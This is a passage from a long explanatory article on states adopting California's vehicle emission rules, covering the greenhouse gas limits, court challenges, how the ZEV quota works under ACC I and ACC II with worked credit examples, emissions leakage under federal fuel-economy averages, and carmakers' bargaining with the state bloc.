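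### Greenhouse gases bring in more states

In September 2004, CARB approved the greenhouse gas limits that California's 2002 law had called for. Cars and small trucks could emit an average of 323 grams per mile in model year 2009 and 205 grams in 2016. These figures are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which combines several gases according to how much they warm the climate. CARB estimated that the last stage would add $1,064 to the cost of a car or small truck, and that the owner would save more than that on fuel. A consultant for the carmakers estimated the average added cost at about $3,000 per vehicle.

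Opponents objected that California's cars produced too small a share of the world's greenhouse gases for the rule to make a noticeable difference. CARB answered that the rule would save drivers money and that other states and countries would follow. California's smog rules had been worth having even if nobody copied them, because they cleaned the air in Los Angeles, but the value of its climate rules depended much more on others adopting them.

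By early 2006, New York, Massachusetts, Vermont, Maine, Connecticut, Rhode Island and New Jersey had added California's greenhouse gas limits to the California rules they already had. The limits also attracted Washington and Oregon, which had little need for California's smog rules because none of their areas violated the federal ozone standards. Both states said they were interested because of greenhouse gases. Washington made its adoption conditional on Oregon's. Pennsylvania and New Jersey had similarly waited for their neighbours a decade earlier, but Washington needed only one other state to act. By 2009 more than a dozen states had adopted the greenhouse gas limits, including Arizona and New Mexico, which later dropped them.

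### The Vermont and California lawsuits

Carmakers challenged these limits in court, arguing that they were fuel-economy standards under another name. A 1975 federal law, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, reserves fuel-economy standards to the federal government and bars state laws "related to" them. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide, so a limit of 205 grams per mile is equivalent to roughly 43 miles per gallon. (The real requirement was somewhat looser, because manufacturers could also earn credit for better air-conditioning systems.) A similar argument had already succeeded in June 2002, when a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ZEV quota, and CARB rewrote the quota to settle the case.

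Vermont won the first decision on the greenhouse gas limits in September 2007, when Judge William Sessions ruled for the state after a full trial in *Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie*. The 1975 law requires the Transportation Department to consider other federal vehicle standards when it sets fuel-economy standards. Sessions held that a California standard counts as one of these once EPA has granted a waiver, and that Vermont's copy has the same status. The court therefore had to reconcile two federal programs, and the usual rule that federal law overrides state law did not apply.

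This step is open to question because a Clean Air Act waiver lifts only the ban in that act, and the fuel-economy law contains no waiver for California. Sessions therefore also considered Vermont's rule as an ordinary state law, and concluded that it would survive anyway. The carmakers had argued that they could not meet the limits without withdrawing many models. Sessions was not persuaded, partly because the industry had often met standards it had first called unworkable.

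Judge Anthony Ishii reached the same result in California that December, in *Central Valley Chrysler-Jeep v. Goldstene*, without a trial. He relied heavily on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had held in April 2007 that EPA could regulate carbon dioxide from cars even though another department was responsible for fuel economy. Ishii reasoned that if a federal limit on carbon dioxide did not conflict with the fuel-economy law, neither did a California limit that EPA had approved.

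Both judges assumed that EPA would grant California's request for a waiver. The request was still pending in August 2007, when McCarthy (2007) reviewed it in *California's Waiver Request to Control Greenhouse Gases Under the Clean Air Act*. EPA refused the waiver eight days after Ishii's decision and granted it only in 2009, when a federal settlement with the carmakers also ended the litigation. No appeals court decided whether Sessions and Ishii were right about the fuel-economy law.

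### Full and partial adopters

The table lists the states that had adopted California's rules by 2009 and still had them in December 2021. The model years come from the California Air Resources Board, whose own table does not include adoption years. Most of those come from the National Academies.

| State | Adopted | Emission limits, first model year | Greenhouse gas limits, first model year | ZEV quota, first model year |
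|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1990 (LEV program 1992) | 1993 | 2009 | 1993 |
| Massachusetts | 1992 | 1995 | 2009 | 1995 |
| Maine | 1993 | 2001 | 2009 | 2001 |
| Vermont | by the late 1990s | 2000 | 2009 | 2000 |
| Pennsylvania | 1998 | 2001 | 2009 | none |
| Connecticut | 2004 | 2008 | 2009 | 2008 |
| Rhode Island | 2004 | 2008 | 2009 | 2008 |
| Washington | 2005 | 2009 | 2009 | none |
| New Jersey | by early 2006 | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 |
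| Oregon | 2006 | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Maryland | 2007 | 2011 | 2011 | 2011 |

Some of these model years oversimplify what happened. New York's 1993 probably refers to the older standards it copied in 1990, because the Second Circuit delayed its LEV program until model year 1996. Pennsylvania adopted California's limits in 1998 as a fallback while it took part in the national program, so carmakers could at first comply by selling the national cars there. The ZEV column is the least reliable. It lists 2001 for Maine, which repealed its quota in 2000 and brought it back in 2005 for model year 2009. It also lists 2000 for Vermont, which told manufacturers they did not have to meet the quota for model years 2001 to 2005 and then set a new start in 2007.

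Like Pennsylvania, Washington adopted the emission limits without the ZEV quota, as did Delaware, which joined with model year 2014. In the 2021 table, California and the states with its emission limits account for 39.6% of the country's new-car sales, and those with a ZEV quota account for 33.7%. Most of the difference comes from Pennsylvania, the largest car market in the Northeast after New York.

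## How a zero-emission sales quota works across several states

Pennsylvania, Washington and Delaware left out California's ZEV quota, which is harder to transfer to another state than its exhaust limits. Meeting an exhaust limit depends mostly on the car's design, so a car that passes in California also passes in Maine. The quota applies to sales, so meeting it in Maine also depends on what people there want to buy. A manufacturer can offer the same electric cars in both states and meet the quota in only one.

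### How manufacturers earned credits through 2025

For model years 2015 to 2025, the quota was part of Advanced Clean Cars I (ACC I), California's package of car rules. The version for 2018 onward is in *Cal. Code Regs. Tit. 13, § 1962.2*. It required manufacturers to submit ZEV credits each year equal to a percentage of their sales of cars and light trucks in the state. The percentage started at 4.5% in 2018 and rose by 2.5 points a year to 22% in 2025. It applied to average sales over three earlier years (2015 to 2017 for model year 2019, for example), so manufacturers knew their obligation in advance.

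A battery-electric car earned credits according to its range:

credits = 0.01 × range in miles + 0.50

The range came from a laboratory test that simulates city driving. A car with less than 50 miles of range earned nothing, and no car could earn more than 4 credits. A car with a 300-mile range earned 3.5.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both a gasoline engine and a battery that can be charged from the grid, earned fewer credits. Each earned 0.30 credits plus 0.01 per mile of electric range, up to 1.10, and another 0.2 if it could drive at least 10 miles on the battery in a more demanding test. Large manufacturers could meet only part of the quota with plug-in hybrids (6 of the 22 percentage points in 2025). Mid-sized manufacturers could meet all of it that way, and small ones had no quota.

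Most electric cars earned several credits each, so a manufacturer could meet a 22% quota with a much smaller share of electric sales. A manufacturer whose sales in a state averaged 100,000 cars needed 22,000 credits in model year 2025. It could earn them by selling 6,286 battery-electric cars with a range of 300 miles, or about 6% of its sales. *What is ZEV?* (2012, updated 2019), an explainer from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a CARB estimate of less than 8% for the whole industry.

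Manufacturers could bank surplus credits for later years or sell them to competitors. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, sold many credits. A large manufacturer that fell short had until the end of the next model year to make up the deficit with credits from fully zero-emission cars. If it didn't, it faced a fine. *California Health and Safety Code section 43211* caps the fine at $5,000 per missing credit, adjusted for inflation. Other states calculate their own penalties.

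### Other states' car markets

Under the identical-standards rule, California's percentages applied unchanged in states with fewer chargers and with colder winters, which reduce the range of electric cars.

California had a head start on charging because it could convert chargers left over from the EV1, an electric car that General Motors briefly marketed there in the 1990s. Christine Kirby, who ran the transportation program at Massachusetts's environmental agency, said in *Quirky rule ensures top spot for Calif. in clean-car race* (Wittenberg, 2016) that California "was in a different place than we were". California also led in sales. Battery-electric cars had 1.41% of its market in 2014, according to the market research company IHS Automotive. Among the nine other states with the quota, the highest shares were 0.67% in Oregon and 0.19% in Connecticut.

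Carmakers also complained that every state that joined increased the number of electric cars they had to sell. When CARB amended the quota in 2003, after their lawsuit, it acknowledged their concern that California's obligations were "multiplied across other states" and responded with the travel provision.

### How the travel provision worked

The travel provision let a manufacturer count an electric car in every state with the quota, no matter where it sold the car. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a version that scaled the credits to the manufacturer's sales in each state. A car that earned two credits in California also earned two in a state where the manufacturer sold as many cars as in California, and one in a state where it sold half as many.

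Suppose a manufacturer sold 200,000 cars in California and 50,000 in Massachusetts, and the quota was 3% in credits. It needed 6,000 credits in California and 1,500 in Massachusetts. If it earned all 6,000 from cars it sold in California, the travel provision gave it

6,000 × (50,000 ÷ 200,000) = 1,500

credits in Massachusetts, which was exactly what it needed there. The result is the same for any percentage and any state, because the credits and the obligation shrink in the same proportion. A manufacturer that earned enough credits in California had therefore complied everywhere, even if it had not sold one electric car in the other states.

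This let the early-adopting states have a ZEV quota for years with very few electric cars on their roads. Manufacturers offered 11 battery-electric models in the United States in model year 2015, but only a handful were on sale outside California. Some companies, including Tesla, Nissan and BMW, sold electric cars in every state anyway.

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, then a leading industry trade association, said that the provision cut the number of ZEVs its members had to sell by more than half. It also predicted that the number would jump by about 150% when the provision ended. Both figures follow from market size, because the nine adopting states together bought about 1.5 times as many cars as California. Without the provision, manufacturers had to sell 2.5 ZEVs for every one they had to sell with it.

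### Who decided when it ended

Besides California, only New York, Massachusetts and Vermont had the quota in 2003. They accepted the travel provision because they wanted time to build chargers while California tested the technology. Their condition was that the provision would end for battery-electric cars by 2012.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then extended the provision twice at the carmakers' request. In 2008 Ford objected to an end date of 2015, saying it would require an "unprecedented quantum leap" in the number of battery-electric cars from one model year to the next. NESCAUM, the northeastern air-quality agency, replied that these cars were close to competing with gasoline cars on cost and should not be covered at all. A few years later, CARB staff proposed extending the provision through model year 2017, and the board agreed. *Vehicle electrification policy study*, by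 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, records that the staff wanted to keep the provision for hydrogen fuel-cell cars until the other states had clear plans for enough hydrogen stations. The final rule kept it for fuel-cell cars through 2025.

The states that had copied the quota had no vote on this. CARB told Wittenberg that it considered all comments without preference for the submitter, so the Massachusetts environmental agency's comments got the same treatment as Chrysler's. The states' interests also differed from California's. In 2008 CARB wrote that the provision would keep California the "central location" for bringing advanced cars from the laboratory to the market. Massachusetts wanted electric cars in Massachusetts, partly because it had its own greenhouse gas targets. Kirby said the supply there had been "spotty".

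The provision may still have helped the quota spread. Without it, states that adopted the quota early would have required manufacturers to sell electric cars where there were almost no chargers, and more manufacturers would probably have fought adoption.

Its effects also lasted after 2017, because manufacturers had built up credits in states where they had sold few electric cars. Tesla's vice president of development, Diarmuid O'Connell, predicted in 2016 that other manufacturers could keep selling electric cars in those states at the current rate until 2022. By October 2018 manufacturers had banked more than 816,000 credits from battery-electric and fuel-cell cars and 251,000 from plug-in hybrids. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, that was enough to comply through 2022 without selling another ZEV.

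### Regional pools

Pooling let a manufacturer use a surplus in one adopting state to cover a shortfall in another. Each car counted only once, unlike under the travel provision, so a credit in Maine meant the manufacturer had sold a car in Maine or another state in the pool.

ACC I grouped the adopting states into two pools, one east of the Mississippi River and one west of it. Manufacturers could move credits within a pool one for one, but transfers between pools carried a 30% premium. A manufacturer that was 100 credits short in Maine could cover the shortfall with 100 credits from New York, but covering the same shortfall in Oregon took 130 eastern credits. California was in neither pool, so manufacturers could not use a surplus there to cover shortfalls in other states. The western pool was of little use at first. According to the California Air Resources Board's 2021 table, Oregon was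 the only state in it with a ZEV quota until Colorado's began in model year 2023.

Pooling was part of an optional arrangement that also lowered the quota outside California for a few years. The arrangement cut the share that had to come from fully zero-emission cars by 37.5% in 2018, 25% in 2019 and 12.5% in 2020, according to a California Air Resources Board summary. Together with a small cut for plug-in hybrids, this reduced a large manufacturer's total quota in 2018 from 4.5% to 3.5%. A manufacturer that missed the lower quota and did not make up the deficit in time went back to the full percentages and lost the right to pool.

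CARB could lower the quota for the adopting states because it wrote the lower percentages into California's own regulation, in a passage that applied only outside California, and the other states then copied the whole text. The identical-standards rule therefore allows some adjustment for local conditions, but only if California makes it.

### The quota from model year 2026

ACC I's quota ended with model year 2025, as the carmakers' current trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), pointed out in a letter to CARB. A state that cannot enforce ACC II has no older quota to fall back on.

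ACC II is much simpler to read, because it counts cars instead of credits. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Final Regulation Order* of August 2022, a zero-emission car with at least 200 miles of range is worth one "vehicle value", however far it can go beyond that. It also has to meet requirements on battery life, warranty and charging. The number a manufacturer needs is:

required values = percentage for the model year × sales volume

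The percentage is 35% in model year 2026. It rises by eight or nine points a year to 76% in 2031, then by six points a year to 100% in 2035. The California Code of Regulations still had this schedule in September 2024. Sales volume is again an average of three earlier years (2022 to 2024 for model year 2026), unless the manufacturer opts to use the current year's sales. From 2035, every manufacturer must use the current year's sales. Small manufacturers have no quota until 2035.

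A manufacturer can meet up to 20% of its requirement with plug-in hybrids. To count as a full vehicle, a hybrid needs an electric range of at least 70 miles, and at least 40 miles in a more demanding test. Through model year 2028, a hybrid with a range of at least 43 miles counts as a fraction of a vehicle. That fraction is its range in miles divided by 100, plus 0.20, up to a maximum of 0.85. A hybrid that can drive 10 miles on its battery in the more demanding test gets an additional 0.15.

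Several other allowances can also reduce the number of electric cars a manufacturer has to sell in a given year:

| Allowance | Where the values come from | Most a manufacturer can use, as a share of its requirement | Model years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early compliance | Electric cars from the two model years before the quota starts, above 20% of the manufacturer's sales | 15% | First three years of the quota |
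| Old credits | ACC I credits left at the end of 2025, divided by 2.1 | 15% a year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Pooling | A surplus in another state with the quota | 25% in 2026, falling to 5% in 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| Environmental justice | Extra value for low-priced models, discounted cars for community car-sharing and some used cars | 5% | Through 2031 |
| Fuel-cell cars | A manufacturer's fuel-cell sales in the state where it sells the most | 10% | 2026 to 2030 |

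Some of these provisions adjust for weaker markets. If plug-in cars averaged less than 7% of a state's sales in model years 2020 to 2022, manufacturers can earn early-compliance values there for plug-in cars above 7% of their sales, instead of 20%. Pooling now includes California and no longer separates states east and west of the Mississippi. The fuel-cell allowance keeps a limited form of the travel provision. If a manufacturer meets 2% of its California requirement with fuel-cell cars, it can count those cars toward 2% of its requirement in each of the other states.

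A state that adopted the rule too late for model year 2026 skips the lowest percentage and starts at 43%, because the requirement depends on the model year, not on how long the state has had the rule. It also misses the most generous year for pooling.

### A manufacturer selling 100,000 cars

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars a year in an adopting state where the quota starts in model year 2026. That year, it sells 12,000 battery-electric cars and 3,000 plug-in hybrids with 45 miles of electric range. Each hybrid counts as 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80 of a vehicle, so together they count as 2,400 vehicles.

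| Step | Vehicle values |
|---|---|
| Required: 35% of 100,000 | 35,000 |
| Earned: 12,000 battery-electric cars and 2,400 from hybrids | 14,400 |
| Shortfall before other allowances | 20,600 |
| Early-compliance values, at the 15% limit | −5,250 |
| Old credits, at the 15% limit | −5,250 |
| Left to cover | 10,100 |
| Pooled values, at the 25% limit | −8,750 |
| Left after pooling | 1,350 |

The limits cap how much of each allowance the manufacturer can use, but it must still have the values. To get 5,250 values from old credits, it needs 11,025 credits in that state. Pooling is harder because the manufacturer needs a surplus in another state. If electric cars are only 12% of its sales in this state, they are unlikely to exceed 35% in many other states. Without pooling, it has to find 10,100 values.

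A manufacturer that falls short can buy ordinary ZEV values from a competitor in the same state, and the rule doesn't limit how much of its requirement it can meet this way. A company that sells 100,000 cars in the state, all of them electric, needs 35,000 values and has 65,000 to spare, which is six times the shortfall. But a seller that knows its customers face a fine can charge nearly as much as the fine.

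A manufacturer that does not buy enough can carry the deficit for three model years. It would have until the end of model year 2029 to make up a deficit from 2026, but could not use old ACC I credits to do so. If it still falls short, California treats each missing vehicle as four credits, the most a car could earn under ACC I, so the maximum fine is $20,000 per vehicle before inflation, or $202 million for 10,100 vehicles.

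The same manufacturer could have met its 2025 quota with 6,286 electric cars. Its 2026 requirement is more than five times that, although the allowances make this first increase considerably smaller.

### Was the 2026 target out of reach?

Carmakers called the quota unrealistic long before ACC II. Ford said so in 2008 about the end of the travel provision, and in 2016 the manufacturers' alliance warned of "a real problem" unless many more people wanted electric cars. By early 2025 carmakers were making similar claims about the first years of ACC II. In a response from the Union of Concerned Scientists, *What the Auto Industry Isn't Telling You About California's Clean Vehicle Rules*, Reichmuth (2025) wrote that much of what people were saying about the rules and the industry's ability to meet them was misleading. He pointed out that ACC II had been under discussion since 2020 and continued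 the earlier ZEV rules. This answers a complaint about short notice well, but it does not settle whether enough people in each state would buy the cars.

A stronger objection to the claim that manufacturers needed 35% electric sales in 2026 is that CARB's credits and allowances could cover part of the quota. The table gives the lowest share of plug-in cars that would satisfy the rule if every manufacturer used early-compliance values, old credits, pooling and environmental justice values up to their yearly limits. It assumes steady sales and a quota that starts in 2026, counts every plug-in car as one vehicle, and leaves out fuel-cell cars and any surplus or deficit carried between years. Buying values from a competitor does not change the statewide result, because the competitor still has to sell the cars that earn them.

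| Model year | Required share | Lowest share with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35% | 14.0% |
| 2027 | 43% | 19.4% |
| 2028 | 51% | 25.5% |
| 2029 | 59% | 41.3% |
| 2030 | 68% | 51.0% |
| 2031 | 76% | 72.2% |
| 2032 | 82% | 82% |
| 2033 | 88% | 88% |
| 2034 | 94% | 94% |
| 2035 | 100% | 100% |

So the industry needed roughly 14% in 2026 in the most favourable case. The real figure was probably higher, since few states would have had enough old credits and surpluses to reach every limit. Manufacturers with very large credit banks could go lower by choosing a five-year limit on old credits instead of the yearly one. The five-year limit is 10% of a manufacturer's combined requirements for 2026 to 2030, and the manufacturer can use it in any of those years. For the manufacturer with 100,000 sales, the limit is 25,600 values. It could use them all in 2026 if it had 53,760 old credits, but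 it would then have none left for the next four years.

Whether the industry could meet the 2026 requirement therefore depended on the state. Where plug-in cars already made up a fifth of sales, it could plausibly have done so with some help from the allowances. In a state where they made up 8%, it would have fallen short even after using all the allowances in the table, and manufacturers would have had to carry deficits into years with higher quotas. The states had also differed widely in 2014, when Oregon's battery-electric share was more than three times Connecticut's.

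The carmakers' case is stronger for the years after 2028. Early-compliance values expire then and the pooling limit keeps falling, so the lowest possible share rises by almost 16 percentage points in a single year. From 2032, manufacturers face the same quota in Maine as in California, and they can cover a shortfall in a weaker market only with surpluses saved from earlier years.

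## What adoption changed for carmakers and for emissions

A carmaker that sells in states with California's rules can build one version of a model to the stricter limits and sell it across the country, or build a cleaner version for those states and a cheaper one for the rest. A driver in Ohio gets a cleaner car because New York adopted the rules only if the carmaker builds a single version.

### One design or two

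Building the stricter version for everyone means paying for better emission controls on cars sold in states that don't require them. Keeping two versions avoids that cost but adds engineering, testing and distribution costs. One design is cheaper when

c × N × (1 − a) < F

where c is the extra cost of the stricter design per car, N is the model's yearly sales nationwide, a is the adopting states' share of those sales, and F is the yearly cost of keeping a second version.

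Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars of one model a year. The stricter design adds $150 per car, and a second version costs $20 million a year.

| Adopting states' share of sales | Cost of the stricter design in the other states | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (California alone) | $26.7 million | $20 million | Two versions |
| 25% | $22.5 million | $20 million | Two versions |
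| 40% | $18 million | $20 million | One version |

The carmaker switches to a single design when adopting states make up a third of its sales. Until then, each new adopting state with 5% of the market lowers the cost of a single design by $1.5 million. When a new state brings the total to a third, the states that never adopted the standards get cleaner cars too.

The result depends heavily on the extra cost per car, and also on sales volume. If the extra cost were $1,500 per car instead of $150, the carmaker would keep two versions until adopters had 93% of the market. If the cost were $150 but the model sold only 50,000 cars a year, a single design would be cheaper even if only California had the standard. So a cheap improvement to an exhaust system can spread across the country after a few other states adopt the standard, or even if none do, while an expensive change to the drivetrain probably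 won't.

Figures for these costs are scarce. When the National Research Council's committee asked manufacturers how emission standards affected their costs, they were reluctant to disclose data they considered proprietary but more willing to describe the kinds of cost involved. General Motors had full-time staff ensuring that its sales in individual states met California's fleet average. Honda called distribution one of its most serious problems under two standards, and tried to certify at least some vehicles to both. The committee also expected inventory and distribution costs to rise as the stricter market spread to more regions. If so, each new state that adopts California's standards makes it more expensive to sell a second version of a vehicle, in addition to making it cheaper to sell a single version everywhere.

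According to the environmental news site Grist, many carmakers have been willing to build all their vehicles to California's standards, even when those were stricter than the federal ones. Sometimes regulators set identical standards, so manufacturers don't have to choose. In October 2001, CARB adopted the same limits as EPA for diesel truck engines from model year 2007. Making separate versions of these engines would have been particularly expensive because they sell in much smaller numbers than cars.

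Wider adoption also has a risk that the formula leaves out. Regulators sometimes set limits that existing technology can't meet, and the technology carmakers develop in response may be defective. If only California has the rule, fewer cars need repair. The committee gave this as a reason for letting one state act as a laboratory.

### Averages and quotas

Carmakers are under the most pressure to build one design when every car sold in an adopting state must meet the same limit. A fleet average like the LEV program's weakens that pressure. According to the National Research Council, averaging reduced the overall cost of compliance. It also let carmakers comply without changing any car.

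For example, a manufacturer that sells a small car emitting 200 grams per mile and a pickup emitting 400 can meet an average of 280 by making the small car 60% of its sales in the adopting states. To reach that share, it can discount the small car there and send more of the pickups elsewhere.

A ZEV quota gives a manufacturer even less reason to change its gasoline cars, since it can comply by selling more electric ones in the states that count them. JATO, a company that sells car-market data, describes a two-tier market in which manufacturers favour ZEV states when they launch electric models and allocate stock. Manufacturers also have some reason to sell electric cars in other states, because more sales help them recover the cost of development. *Will California's Zero Emissions Mandate Alter the Car Landscape*, an older article from the car-buying site Edmunds, reports that Ford, General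 Motors and Nissan were thinking along these lines. But they don't have to sell a fixed share of electric cars in a state like Texas, which has no ZEV quota.

### How a federal average can cancel a state's gains

Averaging causes a bigger problem when a federal average also applies. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, studied California's greenhouse gas limits for cars, which 14 states had moved to adopt. These limits applied alongside the federal corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standard, which sets a minimum average fuel economy for the new cars each manufacturer sells nationwide. The cleaner cars sold in adopting states count towards this average, so the manufacturer can sell less efficient ones elsewhere and still comply. Leakage is the part of the adopting states' emission cut that the resulting higher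 emissions elsewhere cancel out.

An invented example shows how all of the cut can disappear. A manufacturer sells 40,000 cars in adopting states and 60,000 elsewhere. The federal standard, converted to emissions, allows an average of 300 grams per mile, and its cars average exactly 300 in both places. The adopting states then require 270. If nothing else changed, the national average would fall to

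0.4 × 270 + 0.6 × 300 = 288

The manufacturer now has 12 grams to spare, so it can let emissions from its other cars rise to 320 grams (0.4 × 270 + 0.6 × 320 = 300). If it does, the 30-gram cut on each of the 40,000 cars in adopting states is offset by a 20-gram increase on each of the 60,000 cars in other states, and total emissions don't change.

This happens only if the federal limit was keeping the manufacturer from selling dirtier cars. If its cars had already averaged 290 everywhere, it could have sold dirtier ones before the states acted but chose not to, and the state rule gives it no new reason to. Leakage also shrinks when buyers in the other states don't want cars as dirty as the federal limit would allow. If they would choose an average of 310 with no limit at all, the manufacturer stops there, and half the states' cut remains. If the federal government also lowers its own limit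 to 288, the manufacturer has no room to sell dirtier cars in the other states, and the whole cut remains.

A larger bloc of adopting states makes the offset harder. If those states had 70% of this manufacturer's sales, its remaining cars would have to average 370 grams to cancel the cut, and it might need steep discounts to sell them.

### How large was the leakage?

To estimate the effect in the real market, Goulder and colleagues built a simulation covering 2009 to 2020. The working-paper version, *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (2009), describes it in full. The model divides the country into two regions, one with the state standard and one without. Seven manufacturers set the price and fuel economy of their new cars in each region to maximise profit, subject to the federal standard and, in the adopting region, the state standard. A representative household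 in each region chooses among new cars, used cars and other goods. In the central case, adopting states have 41.5% of the market, and the state standard, converted to fuel economy, rises from 24.4 miles per gallon in 2009 to 42.5 in 2020.

In the first year, leakage was about 80%. Most of it came from new cars in the other states, where manufacturers sold more large vehicles and put less fuel-saving equipment in individual models. The rest came from used cars. The state limits made new cars more expensive, so people kept old ones for longer, and old cars tend to burn more fuel. By 2020 leakage was still about 70%.

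New technology did little to reduce leakage. Goulder and colleagues assumed that about 40% of fuel-economy improvements came from inventions that a manufacturer could apply to its cars in every state. But while the federal standard remained binding, manufacturers used these improvements to sell even more large vehicles. Leakage through new cars nearly disappeared only when more than 95% of improvements could be applied in every state, a share they considered implausible.

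The cost of saving a gallon of gasoline fell as the bloc grew, from $9.67 with California alone to $7.77 with the central group of states and $2.99 if every state took part. Even then, used cars cancelled between 24% and 39% of the savings from new ones.

The leakage estimates fell somewhat between versions of the study. A draft from May 2009, *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile*, put leakage at around 80%. The final version of *Unintended Consequences From Nested State and Federal Regulations* gives 74% for the first phase of the state limits and 65% for the second. It finds that leakage roughly doubled the cost per ton of emissions avoided.

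The most debatable assumption is that manufacturers can easily give the same model different fuel economy in different states. If they prefer a single design for the reasons above, drivers in other states automatically get some of the improvement. Manufacturers could still use the room in the federal average to sell more large vehicles, so leakage would fall but probably not disappear.

It is also unclear how tightly the federal standard constrained manufacturers. The working paper assumes that each additional required mile per gallon would have cost them between $50 and $600 per car, but cites other economists' estimate of $8 to $18. When Goulder and colleagues reran the model with this cost set to zero in the first year, total leakage fell only from 70.1% to 68.9%, because the federal standard was due to tighten so quickly that it soon became binding anyway.

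That is no longer true. Congress has since removed the penalties for missing the federal fuel-economy standard, and in autumn 2026 the Trump administration eased the standard itself, which Grist called a largely symbolic step. A carmaker that pays nothing for missing the federal average can sell bigger cars in Texas whether or not it sells cleaner ones in Massachusetts. Leakage therefore probably offsets much less of the emissions savings from state greenhouse gas rules now than it would have in 2009, although national emissions may well be higher than with a strict federal standard.

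Leakage also matters less for smog rules, which clean the air in the adopting states even if cars elsewhere get dirtier.

### Electric cars in the adopting states

In principle, a ZEV quota can leak in the same way. Resources' *Can State-Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles* describes California's quota as nested within the federal standards, so an electric car sold to meet it in New Jersey also counts towards the manufacturer's federal averages.

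Electric cars sell better in adopting states. According to JATO, ZEV states accounted for 57% of new battery-electric sales in the first nine months of 2025 but only 36% of all new-vehicle sales. A new car sold there was about 2.4 times as likely to be battery-electric as one sold elsewhere.

This comparison can't show how much of the difference the quota caused, because the states that adopt it tend to have voters who care more about climate change, and several also subsidise electric cars or chargers. Such differences between states probably explain much of the 2014 gap between Oregon and Connecticut, since both had the same quota and manufacturers could meet it with cars sold in California.

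Recent growth doesn't point to a strong effect either. In the 2025 figures, battery-electric sales grew by 4.1% from the year before in ZEV states and by 26.5% in the other states, which accounted for about four-fifths of the national increase. High percentage growth is easier from a low base, so this doesn't show that the quota failed. Many manufacturers may have been meeting it comfortably by then, because the credit rules required few electric cars. ACC II would have been much harder to meet.

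A better study would follow states before and after they adopted the standards and compare them with similar states that did not. Even that could understate the effect. If a manufacturer meets the quota by cutting the single national price of an electric car, buyers in comparison states such as Florida also get the discount, and sales rise there too.

Used cars also make the comparison less reliable. UC Davis (2025), a response to an executive order from California's governor, estimates that about 250,000 ZEVs first sold in California are now in use in other states. Some had received California subsidies. Its modelling suggests that more could leave if other states offer no incentives for new electric cars, because more of their drivers would buy used ones from California. A count of new sales doesn't capture these moves, so it overstates how many ZEVs stay in California and understates how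 many other states gain.

### What the bloc could bargain for

In May 2009 the Obama administration promised to grant California's waiver and to tighten the federal fuel-economy standard enough to match the adopting states' goals. In exchange, the states agreed to stop separately enforcing their own greenhouse gas limits. The resulting National Program set a national standard for model years 2012 to 2016, and California treated carmakers that met the federal greenhouse gas limits as meeting its own.

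The states probably gained more from this deal than they would have from enforcing their limits. Goulder and colleagues simulated a federal increase equal to the one the states had planned, in line with the targets President Obama had just announced. In the simulation, the federal increase saved 9.8 billion gallons of gasoline by 2020, compared with 4.0 billion under the state limits. This result supports the argument, made by many early supporters of the state limits, that such rules are worth having despite leakage if they bring federal action sooner.

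The bloc gave carmakers a reason to accept one stricter average for the whole country, with several years' notice, because they otherwise faced separate averages across two-fifths of the market. Carmakers were also under federal pressure. General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal rescue money that spring, and since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, carmakers had expected federal greenhouse gas limits eventually. With that added pressure, a smaller bloc might have gotten a similar deal that year, but it might have gotten a worse one in another year.

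Ten years later the federal government was loosening its limits, and California negotiated directly with carmakers. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by 3.7% a year from model year 2022 to 2026. Volvo joined them, and all five signed final agreements in August 2020. By then the federal rule required cuts of about 1.5% a year, down from nearly 5% under the previous rule.

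The agreements covered the cars these companies sold nationwide, so other states didn't need to copy them. Massachusetts had tried and failed to copy California's contracts in the 1990s. A nationwide average also kept companies from offsetting cleaner cars in one state with dirtier ones in another.

In October 2019 General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler took the opposite side, backing the Trump administration in the lawsuits over its withdrawal of California's waiver. The next month California announced that its agencies would buy cars only from companies that recognised its authority to set standards. General Motors left the litigation in November 2020, after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Toyota followed in February 2021. The timing suggests that neither company held a firm view of state power. The five that signed with California seem to have wanted a moderate limit that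 would survive a change of president, while the others relied on the administration in office.

### Why a larger bloc also made federal relief worth more

As the bloc grew, it gained bargaining power, but carmakers also stood to gain more from getting rid of the rules. For the invented model with the $150 design, California's rule costs the carmaker $23.3 million a year when only California has it, with $3.3 million going to the stricter design and $20 million to the second version. The cost reaches $30 million when adopters have a third of the market. Beyond that point, the carmaker already builds every car to the stricter design, so further adoptions add no cost and it has little reason to fight them.

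A sales quota has no such ceiling. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars a year and the quota requires an electric share 15 percentage points above what its customers would choose, so it has to discount those extra cars by $6,000 each. If the quota applies only in California, with 11% of the manufacturer's sales, the discounts cost $99 million a year. If it applies across a bloc with 30% of sales, they cost $270 million. (These numbers are also invented, and a manufacturer might buy credits instead, but then it would be paying a competitor such as Tesla.) Lobbying Congress costs about the same in either case. It can also remove the quota everywhere at once, since the other states' copies depend on California's waiver, whereas lobbying the states requires a separate campaign in each.

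In 2025 Toyota and General Motors both sought federal relief from ACC II. Toyota had invested heavily in ordinary hybrids, which do not count towards the quota. General Motors had announced in 2021 that it aimed to stop selling new cars with exhaust emissions by 2035, the year ACC II would require this. But in May 2025 it asked its salaried employees to urge their senators to revoke the waiver. The company seems to have objected more to the pace and the legal obligation than to electric cars themselves. In autumn 2026 its president, Mark Reuss, still defended its investment in them, telling a conference that "the whole world is moving that way", Grist reported.

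## How adoption came to follow party control, 2010 to 2024

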